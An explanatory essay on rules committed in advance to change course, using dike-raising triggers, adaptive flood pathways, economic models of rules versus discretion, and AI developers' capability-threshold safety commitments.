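# Committing in advance to a change of course: adaptive pathways, conditional approval and capability-triggered AI rules

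## What does it mean to commit in advance to a change of course?

Suppose a coastal town has a dike that will keep the sea out until mean sea level is 50 cm higher than today. Raising the dike is expensive, and nobody knows how soon the town will need to do it. The council passes an ordinance requiring the town to raise the dike by a metre once mean sea level at the harbour has risen 30 cm, instead of building now or leaving the decision to its successors.

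The ordinance is a *state-contingent rule*, a rule fixed in advance that specifies an action for each state of the world. Very different fields use such rules. Flood planners switch measures when the sea reaches set levels, regulators license some medicines on condition that later trials succeed, and AI developers have promised stronger safeguards for models that show certain dangerous abilities in tests. In each case, people decide now what they will do if a condition is met, without knowing whether or when that will happen.

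### The six parts of a contingent rule

The *indicator* (the planning literature calls it a signpost) is the quantity the town watches to tell which state it is in. Here it is mean sea level at the harbour gauge, averaged over several years so that one stormy winter does not set off construction. The *trigger* is the value of the indicator at which the rule requires a change of course, here 30 cm. The *prescribed action* is the extra metre of dike.

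The dike is good for 50 cm of sea-level rise, but the trigger is set at 30 cm so that the next measure is ready before the town needs it. Planners call the 50 cm mark the *adaptation tipping point*, the condition at which a current measure stops meeting its objective. The gap between the trigger and the tipping point has to cover the *lead time*, which is the time needed to detect the change, decide, and put the next measure in place. If the lead time is 15 years, the sea rises 7.5 cm in that time at the 5 mm a year that the town's engineers forecast, and 15 cm at twice that rate. The 20 cm gap is enough for any rate up to about 13 mm a year. A lower trigger would protect the town against a faster rise, but the town would probably build decades too soon.

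The other three parts concern people. The *decider* is whoever determines that the sea has reached 30 cm and orders the work. A council that must also raise the tax to fund the work has more reason to dispute the gauge reading than a national water authority does.

The *default* is what happens if nobody decides anything when the trigger arrives. If the ordinance provides for a dike levy and a call for tenders to start automatically, a new dike gets built even if nobody acts. Without such a provision, the old dike stays as it is. Legislatures mostly work under the second kind of default, and Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, describes the result as "policy drift", in which the law stays the same while circumstances change. In 1983 the US Congress repaired the finances of Social Security, the public pension system, and three of the four official scenarios then showed it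 solvent for at least 75 years. By 2016 the system's trustees expected the money to run out in 2034, and Congress had done almost nothing about the bleaker projections.

The last element is the *amendment procedure*, the steps for changing the rule and the people entitled to take them. If a simple majority can repeal the ordinance on the evening the gauge reads 30 cm, the council has not committed itself to much. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) suggested making economic policy rules deliberately slow to change, for instance by having new rules take effect only two years after Congress passes them, except in emergencies. Such an exception is an *escape clause*, a provision that allows departure from a rule under stated conditions or at a stated cost.

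### Four ways to plan

The town had other ways to plan for the sea. We can compare them by assuming the sea rises 10 mm a year, double the forecast, which makes the old dike too low in year 50 instead of year 100.

A *fixed plan* names actions and dates. The engineers, trusting the forecast, would have scheduled construction from year 80 to year 95, with five years to spare. If the sea rises at the faster rate, a town that keeps to this schedule spends 45 years behind a dike that is too low. In practice someone would abandon the plan well before that, but the town would then have to improvise, with no money set aside and no agreement on what to build.

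Under *free judgement at each moment*, which economists call discretion, the council promises nothing and does what seems best each year. This can work better than any alternative. If the gauge shows 10 cm in year 10 when the forecast was 5 cm, the council can start building at once, twenty years before the ordinance would have required it. But it can also decide every year that building can wait another year, because present taxpayers would pay for work that mainly benefits people living there decades later. The town's safety therefore depends on whether it elects a council that acts early or one that keeps delaying.

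*Scheduled review* fixes when a decision will be made but not what it will be. If the town reviews its defences every 20 years and the council acts at the first review, the dike is ready in year 35. If the council commissions another study and acts at the second review, the dike is ready in year 55, five years late.

Even a promise to review a policy is hard to keep. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 US initiatives that were supposed to revisit existing rules. It found that only five combined a prior commitment to re-evaluate a policy with a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the purpose. Six of the others were official promises of reviews every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had carried them out. The paper's best example, the Environmental Protection Agency's five-yearly review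 of air-quality standards, ran behind schedule, and several reviews began only after lawsuits.

Yet reviewers in that same programme changed the indicator itself, which the town's ordinance could not do. The agency had started by regulating the total weight of particles in the air. When studies linked illness more strongly to the smaller ones, it moved to a standard for particles under 10 micrometres, and later added limits for those under 2.5. A rule written in the 1970s with a trigger for total particles would have remained tied to the wrong measure.

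Under the *state-contingent rule*, construction starts in year 30 and the town has its higher dike in year 45, five years before it is needed. If the sea had risen at the forecast rate, work would have started in year 60 under the same rule. The rule's main attraction is that nobody has to know the rate beforehand. Its drafters also set its limits, perhaps without noticing. If the sea rises 20 mm a year, it passes the trigger in year 15 and the tipping point in year 25, but the dike is not ready until year 30. The gauge also does not detect other dangers, such as a river flooding the town from behind or muskrats tunnelling through the dike.

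Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, use disaster relief to draw a similar distinction between a fixed plan and a contingent rule. A government might rule out all compensation for flood victims, whatever happens, or cap it at 10 per cent of the damaged property's value. Both policies bind the government before a flood, but its response depends on the flood only under the cap.

### Deep uncertainty and the case for flexibility

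A fixed plan can still be sensible under ordinary uncertainty. The town cannot know how high next winter's worst storm surge will be, but it can estimate the odds fairly well from a long series of gauge readings, and an engineer can build for a surge of any chosen rarity. Under *deep uncertainty*, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the possible outcomes.

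The Channel Tunnel, the rail link between England and France, opened in 1994. Most of the studies that forecast its traffic did not account for competition from low-cost airlines or for how the ferry companies would respond on price. Twenty years later, passenger numbers had still not reached the forecasts. Better statistics on past Channel crossings would have done little to improve the forecasts, because the problem was what the models left out.

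When people know this little, they cannot calculate the best plan and then carry it out. They do better to put off costly, irreversible steps, keep several of them available, and wait to see which one they need. The town's ordinance is flexible in this sense because the council did not trust the forecast and chose to rely on a gauge instead.

### Time inconsistency and the case for commitment

Flexibility also has a drawback, and Kydland and Prescott's paper is the classic account of it. *Time inconsistency* is the problem that a plan that is best today will no longer look best to the planner when the time comes to carry it out. Their example is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there, so the government announces that it will not provide dams or levees. If people believed the announcement, they would stay away. But everyone can work out beforehand that once the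 houses are there, the sensible thing for the government to do is protect them. So people build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

Kydland and Prescott assume a government that correctly weighs the future effects of each decision and wants what the public wants. It still ends up worse off, because people act today on what they expect it to do tomorrow. Buol and Vaughan make a similar argument about banks. Supervisors may announce that they will close any bank whose capital falls below 5 per cent of its assets. But if they can still spare a bank to avoid the cost of liquidating it, and bankers expect them to, the bankers will let their capital run down. A trigger that forces supervisors to act gives bankers a reason to keep their capital above that level.

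For the higher dike, the danger from this problem is mainly delay. The problem would matter far more if the ordinance had a second step, under which the town stops defending its lowest quarter once the sea has risen a full metre. Homeowners who expected a future council to relent would keep building there, and every new house would make relenting more likely. The step would work only if people believed decades in advance that the town would carry it out.

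Deep uncertainty is a reason to keep future choices open, while time inconsistency is a reason to bind them. In principle, a conditional commitment can do both. Kydland and Prescott remark in a footnote that a planner can deal with uncertainty by making each decision a function of what can be observed. But someone has to write that function, and under deep uncertainty the drafter does not know what to include. In Kamin's example from climate policy, Congress could write a carbon tax whose rate adjusts automatically to the country's carbon consumption, but it could not readily write a formula that accounts for new research on how strongly temperature responds to emissions.

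Adding more contingencies is not a free remedy either. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough for the public to see at once when a policymaker departs from them, and every added condition makes that harder. (How the balance comes out formally is the subject of the next section.)

### What is a capability threshold?

Developers of large AI models learn much of what a model can do only by testing it, and some abilities would be dangerous if misused. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which further safeguards or obligations apply. An *if-then commitment* is a state-contingent rule based on such a threshold, requiring safeguards Y to be in place if a model has capability X. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that could meaningfully help novices to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer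 that found this ability would have to tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor the model in real time.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) details a version of this commitment that closely resembles the dike example. In place of the 50 cm mark it has a "tripwire", which is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than one in ten, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. Since safeguards take time to prepare, the developer should act when tests suggest that a model is nearing the tripwire, before it has clearly reached it. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays.

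AI developers have no direct measure of how close a model is to the tripwire, as a harbour gauge provides for water level. The direct test would be to give the model to novices and see whether they could make and release a weapon, but nobody can run that test. Testers can instead set people analogous laboratory tasks with harmless materials or, far more cheaply, ask the model biology and chemistry questions that are easier than the real task. If the model fails the easier questions, it is probably a long way from the tripwire, unless the testers did not know how to get its best work out of it. Passing them is much weaker evidence that the model could help with the real task.

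Some governments have therefore used a cruder indicator. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A developer can count these operations, but the count is only a proxy for what the model can do.

The human parts of the rule also differ from the town's. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. Nine contained capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve had provisions for updating the policy. These policies are largely voluntary, so the company that wrote the rule is often also the decider and can usually amend it.

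Capability-triggered AI rules face both of the problems described above in a severe form. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, warned that many of the tests and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, and that the most important risks might be ones nobody had thought of. This favors keeping the rules easy to change. But a developer that has promised to hold back a dangerous model will have to decide whether to do so just when the model is most valuable and a rival may be close behind. Karnofsky therefore allows early voluntary commitments to include an escape clause in case a competitor outside the scheme is about to build something more capable. Such a clause may keep careful developers from losing the race, but it also releases them when the pressure to break the promise is greatest.

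Can one rule provide both commitment and flexibility? It would have to hold people to an action they will be tempted to delay, while leaving room for facts its drafters could not foresee.

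## When does a contingent rule beat a fixed plan or free judgement?

In 1977, Kydland and Prescott found an argument for rules that applies even when officials know everything they need to know. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, every earlier general argument for monetary rules was weakened because discretion seemed better. A capable official could follow a good policy without being bound to it, and could also depart from it when something unexpected happened. Milton Friedman had argued for rules on the ground that officials know too little about when their policies take effect and how strongly, but that argument loses force as officials learn.

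### How a free hand can make things worse

Their proof needs only two periods. The government chooses a policy in each, π₁ and π₂, and the public makes a decision in each, x₁ and x₂. Everyone agrees on a function S that measures how good the outcome is, given all four choices. The public looks ahead, so x₁ depends on π₂ as well as on π₁. In the flood-plain example, x₁ is the number of houses people build and π₂ is the levee.

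By the second period x₁ is history. A government that picks the best π₂ at that point weighs its direct effect on S against its effect through x₂, and has found the best policy when the two sum to zero:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0

(X₁ and X₂ are the functions that describe how the public responds.) A government that fixed π₂ at the outset would count one more effect, the change in what people do in the first period because they expect π₂. That adds a term to the left-hand side:

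(∂X₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The two conditions agree only if this term is zero, which means that either people's early decisions do not depend on the policy they expect, or changes in those decisions do not affect S. Otherwise, a government that is not bound by a rule leaves out an effect of its policy, because the houses are already built when it chooses.

Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when prices rise faster than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 6 per cent, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The government wants 4 per cent unemployment and no inflation, and it minimises the sum of the squared deviations from these two targets. If people expect no inflation, the government's best choice is 1 per cent inflation, which lowers unemployment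 to 5 per cent. But people can work this out, so they expect 1 per cent, and the best choice then becomes 1.5. This continues until both expected and actual inflation are 2 per cent and unemployment is back at 6. A government that was unable to inflate would have had the same unemployment and stable prices.

Economists already accepted this reasoning in other fields. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to cancel its patent and let everyone use it, but few would recommend this because inventors who expected it would have less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott complained that the same economists overlooked the problem when advising on inflation and unemployment.

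Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that revised its tax credit for business investment as evidence came in. Each change in the credit altered how firms invested, so economists re-estimated the firms' behaviour and the government chose a new best credit. In one run, the first two rounds improved performance, but it worsened after the third, and the process settled on a policy clearly inferior to leaving the credit alone. The shortfall was roughly equivalent to missing every target by 10 per cent on average. In another run, the process never settled, and the economy's swings grew with each round.

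### What a rigid rule costs

Kydland and Prescott thought that, until economists had a tested theory of economic fluctuations, it was safer to rely on fixed plans such as constant growth of the money supply and constant tax rates. These plans remove the temptation to inflate, but they leave the government with no response when conditions change.

*Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) models the drawbacks of both a fixed plan and free judgement. Workers and firms agree on wages, then a shock hits employment, and then the government sets the exchange rate. If the government has fixed the rate irrevocably, the whole shock falls on employment, and the expected loss grows with the variance of the shocks. If it can choose the rate freely, it can cushion the shock by devaluing. But wage-setters know that it would also like to devalue in ordinary times to raise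 employment, so they set wages higher in anticipation, and the country gets permanent inflation without the extra jobs. Which regime is better depends on how variable the shocks are, how strong the temptation to devalue is and how harmful inflation is.

A third policy in the same model is better than either. The government binds itself to a formula that requires it to offset part of each shock and forbids it from trying to raise employment in ordinary times. Average inflation is then zero, and employment is still partly protected from shocks. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, call this a feedback rule and point out that a country using one would need only a technical institute to carry out the formula, not an independent central bank.

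This is a state-contingent rule. It has no drawbacks in theory, but in practice its drafters must be able to list the shocks, and someone must be able to measure them. Halac and Yared, writing about limits on government deficits, assume that no constitution can prescribe a policy for every shock.

### A small model of the choice

A simple model with made-up numbers shows how accurate the measurement has to be. The state of the world and the action are both numbers, and the best action equals the state. The state varies around a known average with variance V, and the loss is the squared difference between the action taken and the best one.

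A fixed plan sets the action at the average state, so its expected loss is the variance of the state, V. A decider with free judgement sees the state exactly but always errs in the same direction by a bias b, so the loss is b². (In the inflation example, b was 2 percentage points, and inflation added 2² = 4 to the government's loss for no benefit.) A contingent rule ties the action to an indicator. If the correlation between the indicator and the state is r, the indicator accounts for a share r² of the variance, leaving an expected loss of V(1 − r²).

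| How the action is chosen | Expected loss | Loss when V = 4 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | V | 4 |
| Free judgement | b² | 1 |
| Contingent rule, r² = 0.9 | V(1 − r²) | 0.4 |
| Contingent rule, r² = 0.5 | V(1 − r²) | 2 |

The rule is the best of the three when the indicator is good. When the indicator is mediocre, the rule still halves the loss of the fixed plan, but free judgement does better. The rule and free judgement perform equally well at r² = 1 − b²/V, which is 0.75 here.

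That break-even point rises as the world becomes more changeable. Greater variability favours a contingent rule over a fixed plan, but it weakens the rule's case against judgement. If V rises from 4 to 10, the rule needs an r² above 0.9 to beat judgement, because the indicator now misses a share of a much larger variance while the biased official still errs by 1. A stronger bias lowers the break-even point. At b = 1.5 and V = 4, an r² of 0.44 is enough.

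The model overstates how well judgement performs because it assumes the decider sees the state exactly, which no real decider does. If the decider's reading of the state has an error variance of 1, the loss from judgement rises from 1 to 2, and even the rule with r² = 0.5 does as well.

The model also overstates the rule's advantage, because it assumes that the drafters know how strongly to respond to the indicator. If they instead take the indicator at face value and respond one for one, and it varies as much as the state does, the loss is 2V(1 − r). This error hardly matters at r² = 0.9, where the loss is 0.41, but at r² = 0.5 the loss is 2.3, and below r² = 0.25 the rule does worse than the fixed plan. Under deep uncertainty, the drafters may not know which of these cases applies.

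Economists disagree about how large b is in practice. Many came to think that central bankers who understand Kydland and Prescott's argument and value their credibility can resist the temptation on their own. But Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues calculate in *Monetary Policy without Commitment* that a central bank unable to commit itself causes a large welfare loss compared with one that keeps to an inflation target.

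### Rules that people can break

The table assumes that the decider always follows the rule. Suppose instead that whenever the rule calls for something the decider would not have chosen, the decider drops it with probability q and uses judgement. In this model the rule and the decider almost never agree exactly, so the expected loss is (1 − q)V(1 − r²) + qb². At r² = 0.9 that comes to 0.4 + 0.6q. Following the rule half the time gives a loss of 0.7, which is worse than the 0.4 from always following it but better than the 1 from judgement alone. At r² = 0.5 the expected loss is 2 − q, so it falls as breaches become more frequent.

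The break-even point stays at 0.75 whatever q is. Taken literally, this means that an unreliable rule is worth having whenever a reliable one would be. I would not rely on that result, because the model leaves out people who trusted the rule and made plans around it. If each breach adds a further loss of 2 by upsetting those plans, the rule with r² = 0.9 beats judgement only while q is below about 0.23.

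Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, use the same device in a proper economic model. Their central bank announces the best available plan and then abandons it with a constant probability that the public knows. That probability measures the bank's credibility on a scale from full commitment to full discretion.

A constant q implies that breaches are accidental. It would be better if people broke the rule when the indicator had gone badly wrong, but not when the rule was merely inconvenient. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Lohmann (1992) designed an institution for this purpose.

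Her starting point was a proposal by the economist Kenneth Rogoff to hand monetary policy to a "conservative" central banker, someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a banker keeps average inflation low but responds too little when a shock hits output. Debelle and Fischer found signs of that cost in the record of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, one of the most independent in the world. Between 1981 and 1986 Germany gave up about 3.6 per cent of a year's output for each percentage point by which it cut inflation. The United States, whose central bank had less of a reputation for toughness, gave up about 1.8 per cent per point between 1980 and 1984. (Two countries with different labour markets are thin evidence, though Debelle and Fischer saw a similar pattern across industrial countries.)

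Lohmann's remedy is to let the government dismiss the banker, but with a penalty for doing so that is fixed beforehand. After a small shock, the penalty would outweigh the government's gain from dismissal, so the banker can ignore its wishes. After an extreme shock, the government would accept the penalty, and the banker, knowing this, supports output to avoid dismissal. Debelle and Fischer describe the result as a policy that responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones. Britain has a provision of this kind, which lets the Treasury give the Bank of England instructions in "extreme economic circumstances".

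The small model can reproduce the effect. When r² is 0.75, a strict rule and free judgement both have an expected loss of 1. If the decider can override the rule by accepting a personal penalty of 4, in the same units as the loss, and the rule's errors follow a bell curve, the expected loss falls to about 0.74. The decider, who always wants an action 1 higher than the best one, overrides the rule about one time in six, almost always because the rule has set the action more than 1 too low.

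Lohmann's result assumes that the government and the banker both see the shock before they act, that the government can set the penalty for dismissal in advance, and that this penalty is neither so low that the government would accept it every year nor so high that it never would. It also matters who bears the penalty. In the numerical example, if the penalty of 4 were a loss to society as well, the total would come to about 1.4 and the override would do more harm than good. Obstfeld likewise argues that the penalty for devaluation should fall on the policymaker alone, as a salary cut paid into the government's budget would.

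Even a penalty of the right size may fail, and Obstfeld's explanation is the best argument against escape clauses. If wage-setters expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which reduce employment at the current exchange rate. A milder shock is then enough to make devaluing worth the political penalty, so the expectation makes devaluation more likely. The same penalty can therefore lead to a good outcome, with rare devaluations and moderate wages, or to one far worse than a permanently fixed rate. In the bad outcome, the country suffers even in years when it does not devalue, because wages were set in expectation of a devaluation. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy, where unemployment was 12 per cent in 1989, against a European Community average of 9.6 per cent.

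### Judgement within limits

Someone must be able to detect a breach to penalise it, but courts and other outsiders may be unable to verify whether a trigger has been reached. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study the extreme case, in which only the decider sees the state. They note that if outsiders could verify the state, a contract could depend on it directly, and the conflict between commitment and flexibility would disappear.

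The main example is a person who wants to save but knows they will be tempted to spend, and the same mathematics covers a constitution that limits public spending. The need for public services is a number θ, which the government observes and the citizens do not. The government is biased towards spending and behaves as if the need were θ/β, where β is less than 1. The constitution can forbid certain levels of spending but cannot fine or reward the government, so the problem is to choose which levels to forbid.

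The rule should always include a cap on spending. Suppose the true need, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.8, so the government exaggerates every need by a quarter. When the true need is above 1.2, the government wants to spend more than even the greatest possible need would justify. Citizens therefore lose nothing useful from a cap set at what that need would justify.

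The best cap is tighter still. Lowering it a little further blocks some spending that the government's information would have justified, but it blocks more spending that only the government's bias explains. With these numbers, the optimal cap begins to bind at a need of 1. Below that, the government spends as much as it likes, including the excess from exaggerating the need. Above 1, it can spend no more than would be right for a need of 1.25, the average of all needs between 1 and 1.5.

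A stronger bias calls for a tighter cap. At β = 0.6, the cap binds when need is about 0.64 or higher. At β = 0.5, it binds at every level of need, so the government spends the same amount whatever happens, and the best form of bounded judgement becomes a fixed plan. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe reached a similar result for inflation in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (2005). They found that a legal ceiling on inflation is best when the central bank knows things about the economy that the public does not. The worse the bank's time inconsistency is relative to the value of what it knows, the less freedom it should have, and in severe cases it should have none.

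Amador and colleagues prove that a simple cap is the best rule for the constitution if and only if the probability density of need, θ, does not fall too steeply in the range below the cap. For β = 0.8, a 1 per cent rise in need may reduce the density by at most 6 per cent. When the bias is mild, almost any distribution meets the condition. Where the density falls faster than the condition allows, citizens do better if the rule also forbids some intermediate amounts, because more of the governments that wanted those amounts will then move down than up.

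All this assumes that the bias always points the same way and that the drafters know both its size and the distribution of needs. The distribution is hard to know under deep uncertainty. Needs must also have an upper limit. Without one, the best rule can switch between complete freedom and none. For one family of heavy-tailed distributions, Amador and colleagues find that the best constitution leaves the government completely free if its bias is mild relative to how common extreme needs are, and otherwise allows it only a single fixed amount. A drafter who doesn't know how common extreme needs are may therefore be unable to choose between these two rules.

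An escape clause becomes useful again when outsiders can pay to find out the truth. Halac and Yared add an audit to the problem in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the decider choose anything up to a threshold. To go beyond it, the decider must ask for an audit and then take whatever action the audit supports.

### Three premises

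The argument for a contingent rule over a fixed plan or free judgement assumes that the drafters can name the relevant states of the world, that the indicator tracks those states, and that people follow the rule.

In the small model the naming is easy, since the state is a single number and everyone knows which. Suppose, though, that the best action also depends on something the drafters left out, unrelated to their indicator and with a variance of 1. The rule with r² = 0.9 then loses 1.4 instead of 0.4. A decider who notices the new factor still loses 1, and judgement wins. (States that nobody listed are the subject of a later section.)

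People estimate the correlation between an indicator and the underlying state from past data, and that correlation can change once a policy depends on it. This happened to Kydland and Prescott's simulated government, because firms responded to each new tax credit by investing differently. Sea level does not react to a town's ordinance, but an indicator that describes what people do may react to policy, as with the unemployment rates to which some central banks have tied their interest rates.

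Most of the models above simply assume a penalty for breaking the rule. In a later article, Lohmann argues that this penalty comes from an audience, the people who would punish a government for going back on its word, and is therefore neither zero nor infinite. Some breaches destroy an institution's credibility, while others have no consequences because nobody notices or cares enough to object.

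## How do flood and sea-level plans schedule their switches?

Flood planners have two advantages over central bankers. Much of what they need to know is captured by one number, the height of the sea, and their policies don't affect it. This should make coastal planning one of the easiest settings for a contingent rule.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two older planning methods into a new one, which planners in the Netherlands and New Zealand have since adopted. In the first, *adaptive policymaking*, planners draw up one basic plan and look for ways it could fail. They guard against some failures immediately, for example by spreading a risk. For others, they choose indicators and triggers and prepare a response, which can be a small correction or, if the plan's assumptions no longer hold, a complete reassessment. This method offers little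 help with deciding the order of measures. In the second, *adaptation pathways*, planners list possible measures, work out how long each would last, and map the routes from one to another, but the method gives no guidance on turning the map into a plan.

The combined method is based on adaptation tipping points, such as the 50 cm of sea-level rise at which the town's old dike becomes too low. Dutch officials had reason to want such a concept, because they had to redo plans that relied on the old national climate scenarios when new ones came out in 2006. A tipping point like the 50 cm mark is the same in every scenario, and a new forecast changes only the year in which the sea is expected to reach it. Planners can therefore know exactly what will make a measure fail even if they have very little idea when it will happen.

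### From an objective to a map

The method has ten steps, which Haasnoot and colleagues work through for the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. Planners first define success, because they need an objective to judge when a measure has failed. For the IJsselmeer, the objective was no floods for the next hundred years, a water shortage no more than once in ten years, and no harm to nature. The planners then compare this objective with futures in which no one takes new measures. In the Dutch scenarios, the sea rises 35 to 85 cm by 2100, summers become slightly wetter or much drier, and the population of 16 million falls to 12 million or grows to 24 million.

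Next they list possible measures and estimate how long each would meet the objective. Haasnoot and colleagues call this date a *sell-by date*. They estimated that the existing policy would last about 30 years, or about 10 years longer with better operation. Raising the lake by 10 cm, which the existing dikes and sluices allow, would be enough until 2050–2060. Raising it by 60 cm would be enough until 2070–2090, and raising it by 1.1 m until after 2100. However, a higher lake could drown shallows that protected species depend on.

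These dates came from expert judgement and preliminary modelling. Newer model results, mentioned in the same paper, gave the existing policy about 50 years instead of 30. Haasnoot and colleagues accept dates that are only roughly right, such as "in about 50 years, at the earliest 40 and at the latest 60", because planners use them to draw the map and rely on monitoring to decide when to switch. Vague targets are a bigger problem than approximate dates because they make it impossible to establish that a measure has failed, yet policymakers sometimes prefer them.

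In the fifth step, the planners join the measures into a map that looks like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and transfer stations show which measures can replace it. The planners leave out routes that make no sense, such as starting with a drastic measure that would still be available later. They then choose a few preferred routes.

People with different politics would choose different routes through the IJsselmeer map. Someone who trusts the state to control water would manage the lake's level, an environmentalist would change crops and land use, and a believer in markets would rely on new technology. But all three could accept using water more efficiently first, so the plan can start with that and leave the choice among the other measures for later.

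The seventh step adds the triggers and the preparations needed to keep later routes open. The Netherlands does not need a much higher IJsselmeer before about 2080, but building on the shores in the meantime may rule that option out, so the planning rules are needed now. The remaining steps are to write the plan, carry out the measures that cannot wait, and monitor the indicators, leaving all other measures until a trigger is reached.

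### A map for the town

The coastal town from the earlier sections could draw a map with three new measures: a low wall on top of the existing dike, a dike raised by a metre, and a storm-surge barrier across the harbour mouth. The wall's foundations would take up ground that a higher dike needs, so if the town built the wall, it could later switch only to the barrier.

| Measure | Tipping point (sea-level rise from today) | Year reached at 5 mm a year | Year reached at 10 mm a year | Lead time | Permitted transfers |
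|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dike | 50 cm | 100 | 50 | none | wall, higher dike, barrier |
| Low wall on the dike | 80 cm | 160 | 80 | 5 years | barrier |
| Dike raised by a metre | 150 cm | 300 | 150 | 15 years | barrier |
| Storm-surge barrier | 250 cm | 500 | 250 | 30 years | none on this map |

Doubling the rate of sea-level rise halves the time until each date in the table but doesn't change the tipping points. The town can go straight to the barrier, or start with the wall or the higher dike and build the barrier later. The wall looks like the cheapest way to cope with more than 50 cm of rise, but whether it is a good choice depends on how long the barrier takes to build.

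### Setting the trigger early enough

The reasoning behind the ordinance's 30 cm trigger applies to every switch on the map. If the old measure's tipping point is T, the new measure's lead time is L and the sea rises at a steady rate r, the trigger must be no higher than

T − r × L

The barrier has a lead time of 30 years. At 5 mm a year, the sea rises 15 cm in that time. The wall fails when the sea has risen 80 cm, so a town that has built it must start on the barrier by the time the rise reaches 65 cm.

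Suppose the town sets the trigger at 65 cm in its ordinance and the rate of sea-level rise then doubles to 10 mm a year. The sea rises the last 15 cm in 15 years, when the barrier is only half finished. By the time the barrier is ready, the sea has risen 95 cm and the town has spent 15 years behind a wall that is too low. At the faster rate, the margin should have been 30 cm and the trigger 50 cm.

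But 50 cm is also the point at which the wall takes over from the old dike. If the sea rose 10 mm a year, the town would have to start on the barrier as soon as it needed the wall, and even earlier if the sea rose faster. A stopgap gives the town time to wait and learn only if it lasts longer than the next measure takes to build. At 5 mm a year, the wall on this map gives the town 30 years before it must start on the barrier.

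A steady rate is also the easy case. What matters is the average rate over the coming 30 years, which nobody can measure when the trigger arrives. If the rise is 5 mm a year when work on the barrier starts and climbs evenly to 10 mm a year by the end, the sea rises 225 mm in those 30 years. A town that left a margin of 150 mm gets its barrier about eight years late. (An indicator that grows exponentially leaves even less time, as a later section explains.)

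A ten-year average shows the sea level of about five years ago, so a town that relies on one also loses part of its lead time to detection. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that most measures cannot take effect immediately when the previous measure reaches its sell-by date, so planners have to subtract the lead time from the dates on a pathway map before using them.

### False alarms and late warnings

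A very low trigger avoids late warnings but causes more false alarms. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, calculated how well a community could balance these two risks using real tide gauges. They decided against using mean sea level alone, because over a decade it swings with El Niño and slower Pacific cycles. Waiting for a disaster is also unreliable, because a run of early storms can prompt people to act too soon, and a decade with few storms can leave them too little time. Stephens and colleagues therefore used small floods to warn of large ones.

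One study defined a tipping point, a trigger and an early signal, each as the start of a ten-year period with five storm tides of a given height. For the tipping point, the height was that of the flood to be avoided, which now has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. The trigger used a lower height that now has a 5 per cent chance each year. The early signal, at which people start planning and consulting, used a height with an 18 per cent chance. The study then combined hourly records from six New Zealand gauges with projections of sea-level rise under low, medium and high emissions.

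Across all sites and projections, the median starting year was 2030 for the signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the tipping point, but the ranges around these years overlapped. Stephens and colleagues were 80 per cent confident that the signal would come before the tipping point, but only 50 per cent confident that the trigger would. Counting smaller floods would raise confidence in the trigger, but a community might then act several decades early. The researchers concluded that physical indicators alone would be hard to make both safe and timely, and recommended also watching social and economic ones, such as insurers withdrawing cover.

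Even the median gap of 11 years is short. A community cannot be sure it is in a ten-year period with five floods until the fifth flood, which may come just before the damaging period begins. A measure with a 30-year lead time would then be ready in the early 2080s.

The definitions also worked badly on other kinds of coast. At Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, extreme sea levels are not much higher than an ordinary high tide, so a small rise turns rare floods into common ones. The signal was already occurring there, and the tipping point followed too closely for the trigger to be much use. At Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, which have large storm surges, the tipping point was unlikely to arrive before 2200. Stephens and colleagues had to choose new definitions for each type of coast. They calculated all their dates on the assumption that storms will behave as they have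 in the past while the sea rises.

A simpler trigger is easier to check but may be less reliable. According to the Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions, a draft land-use plan from Pacific Grove, California, used a sea-level rise of more than 3 inches (about 76 mm), averaged over a year, as its trigger. El Niño can raise the sea along that coast for months, so a single unusual year might set off the trigger early.

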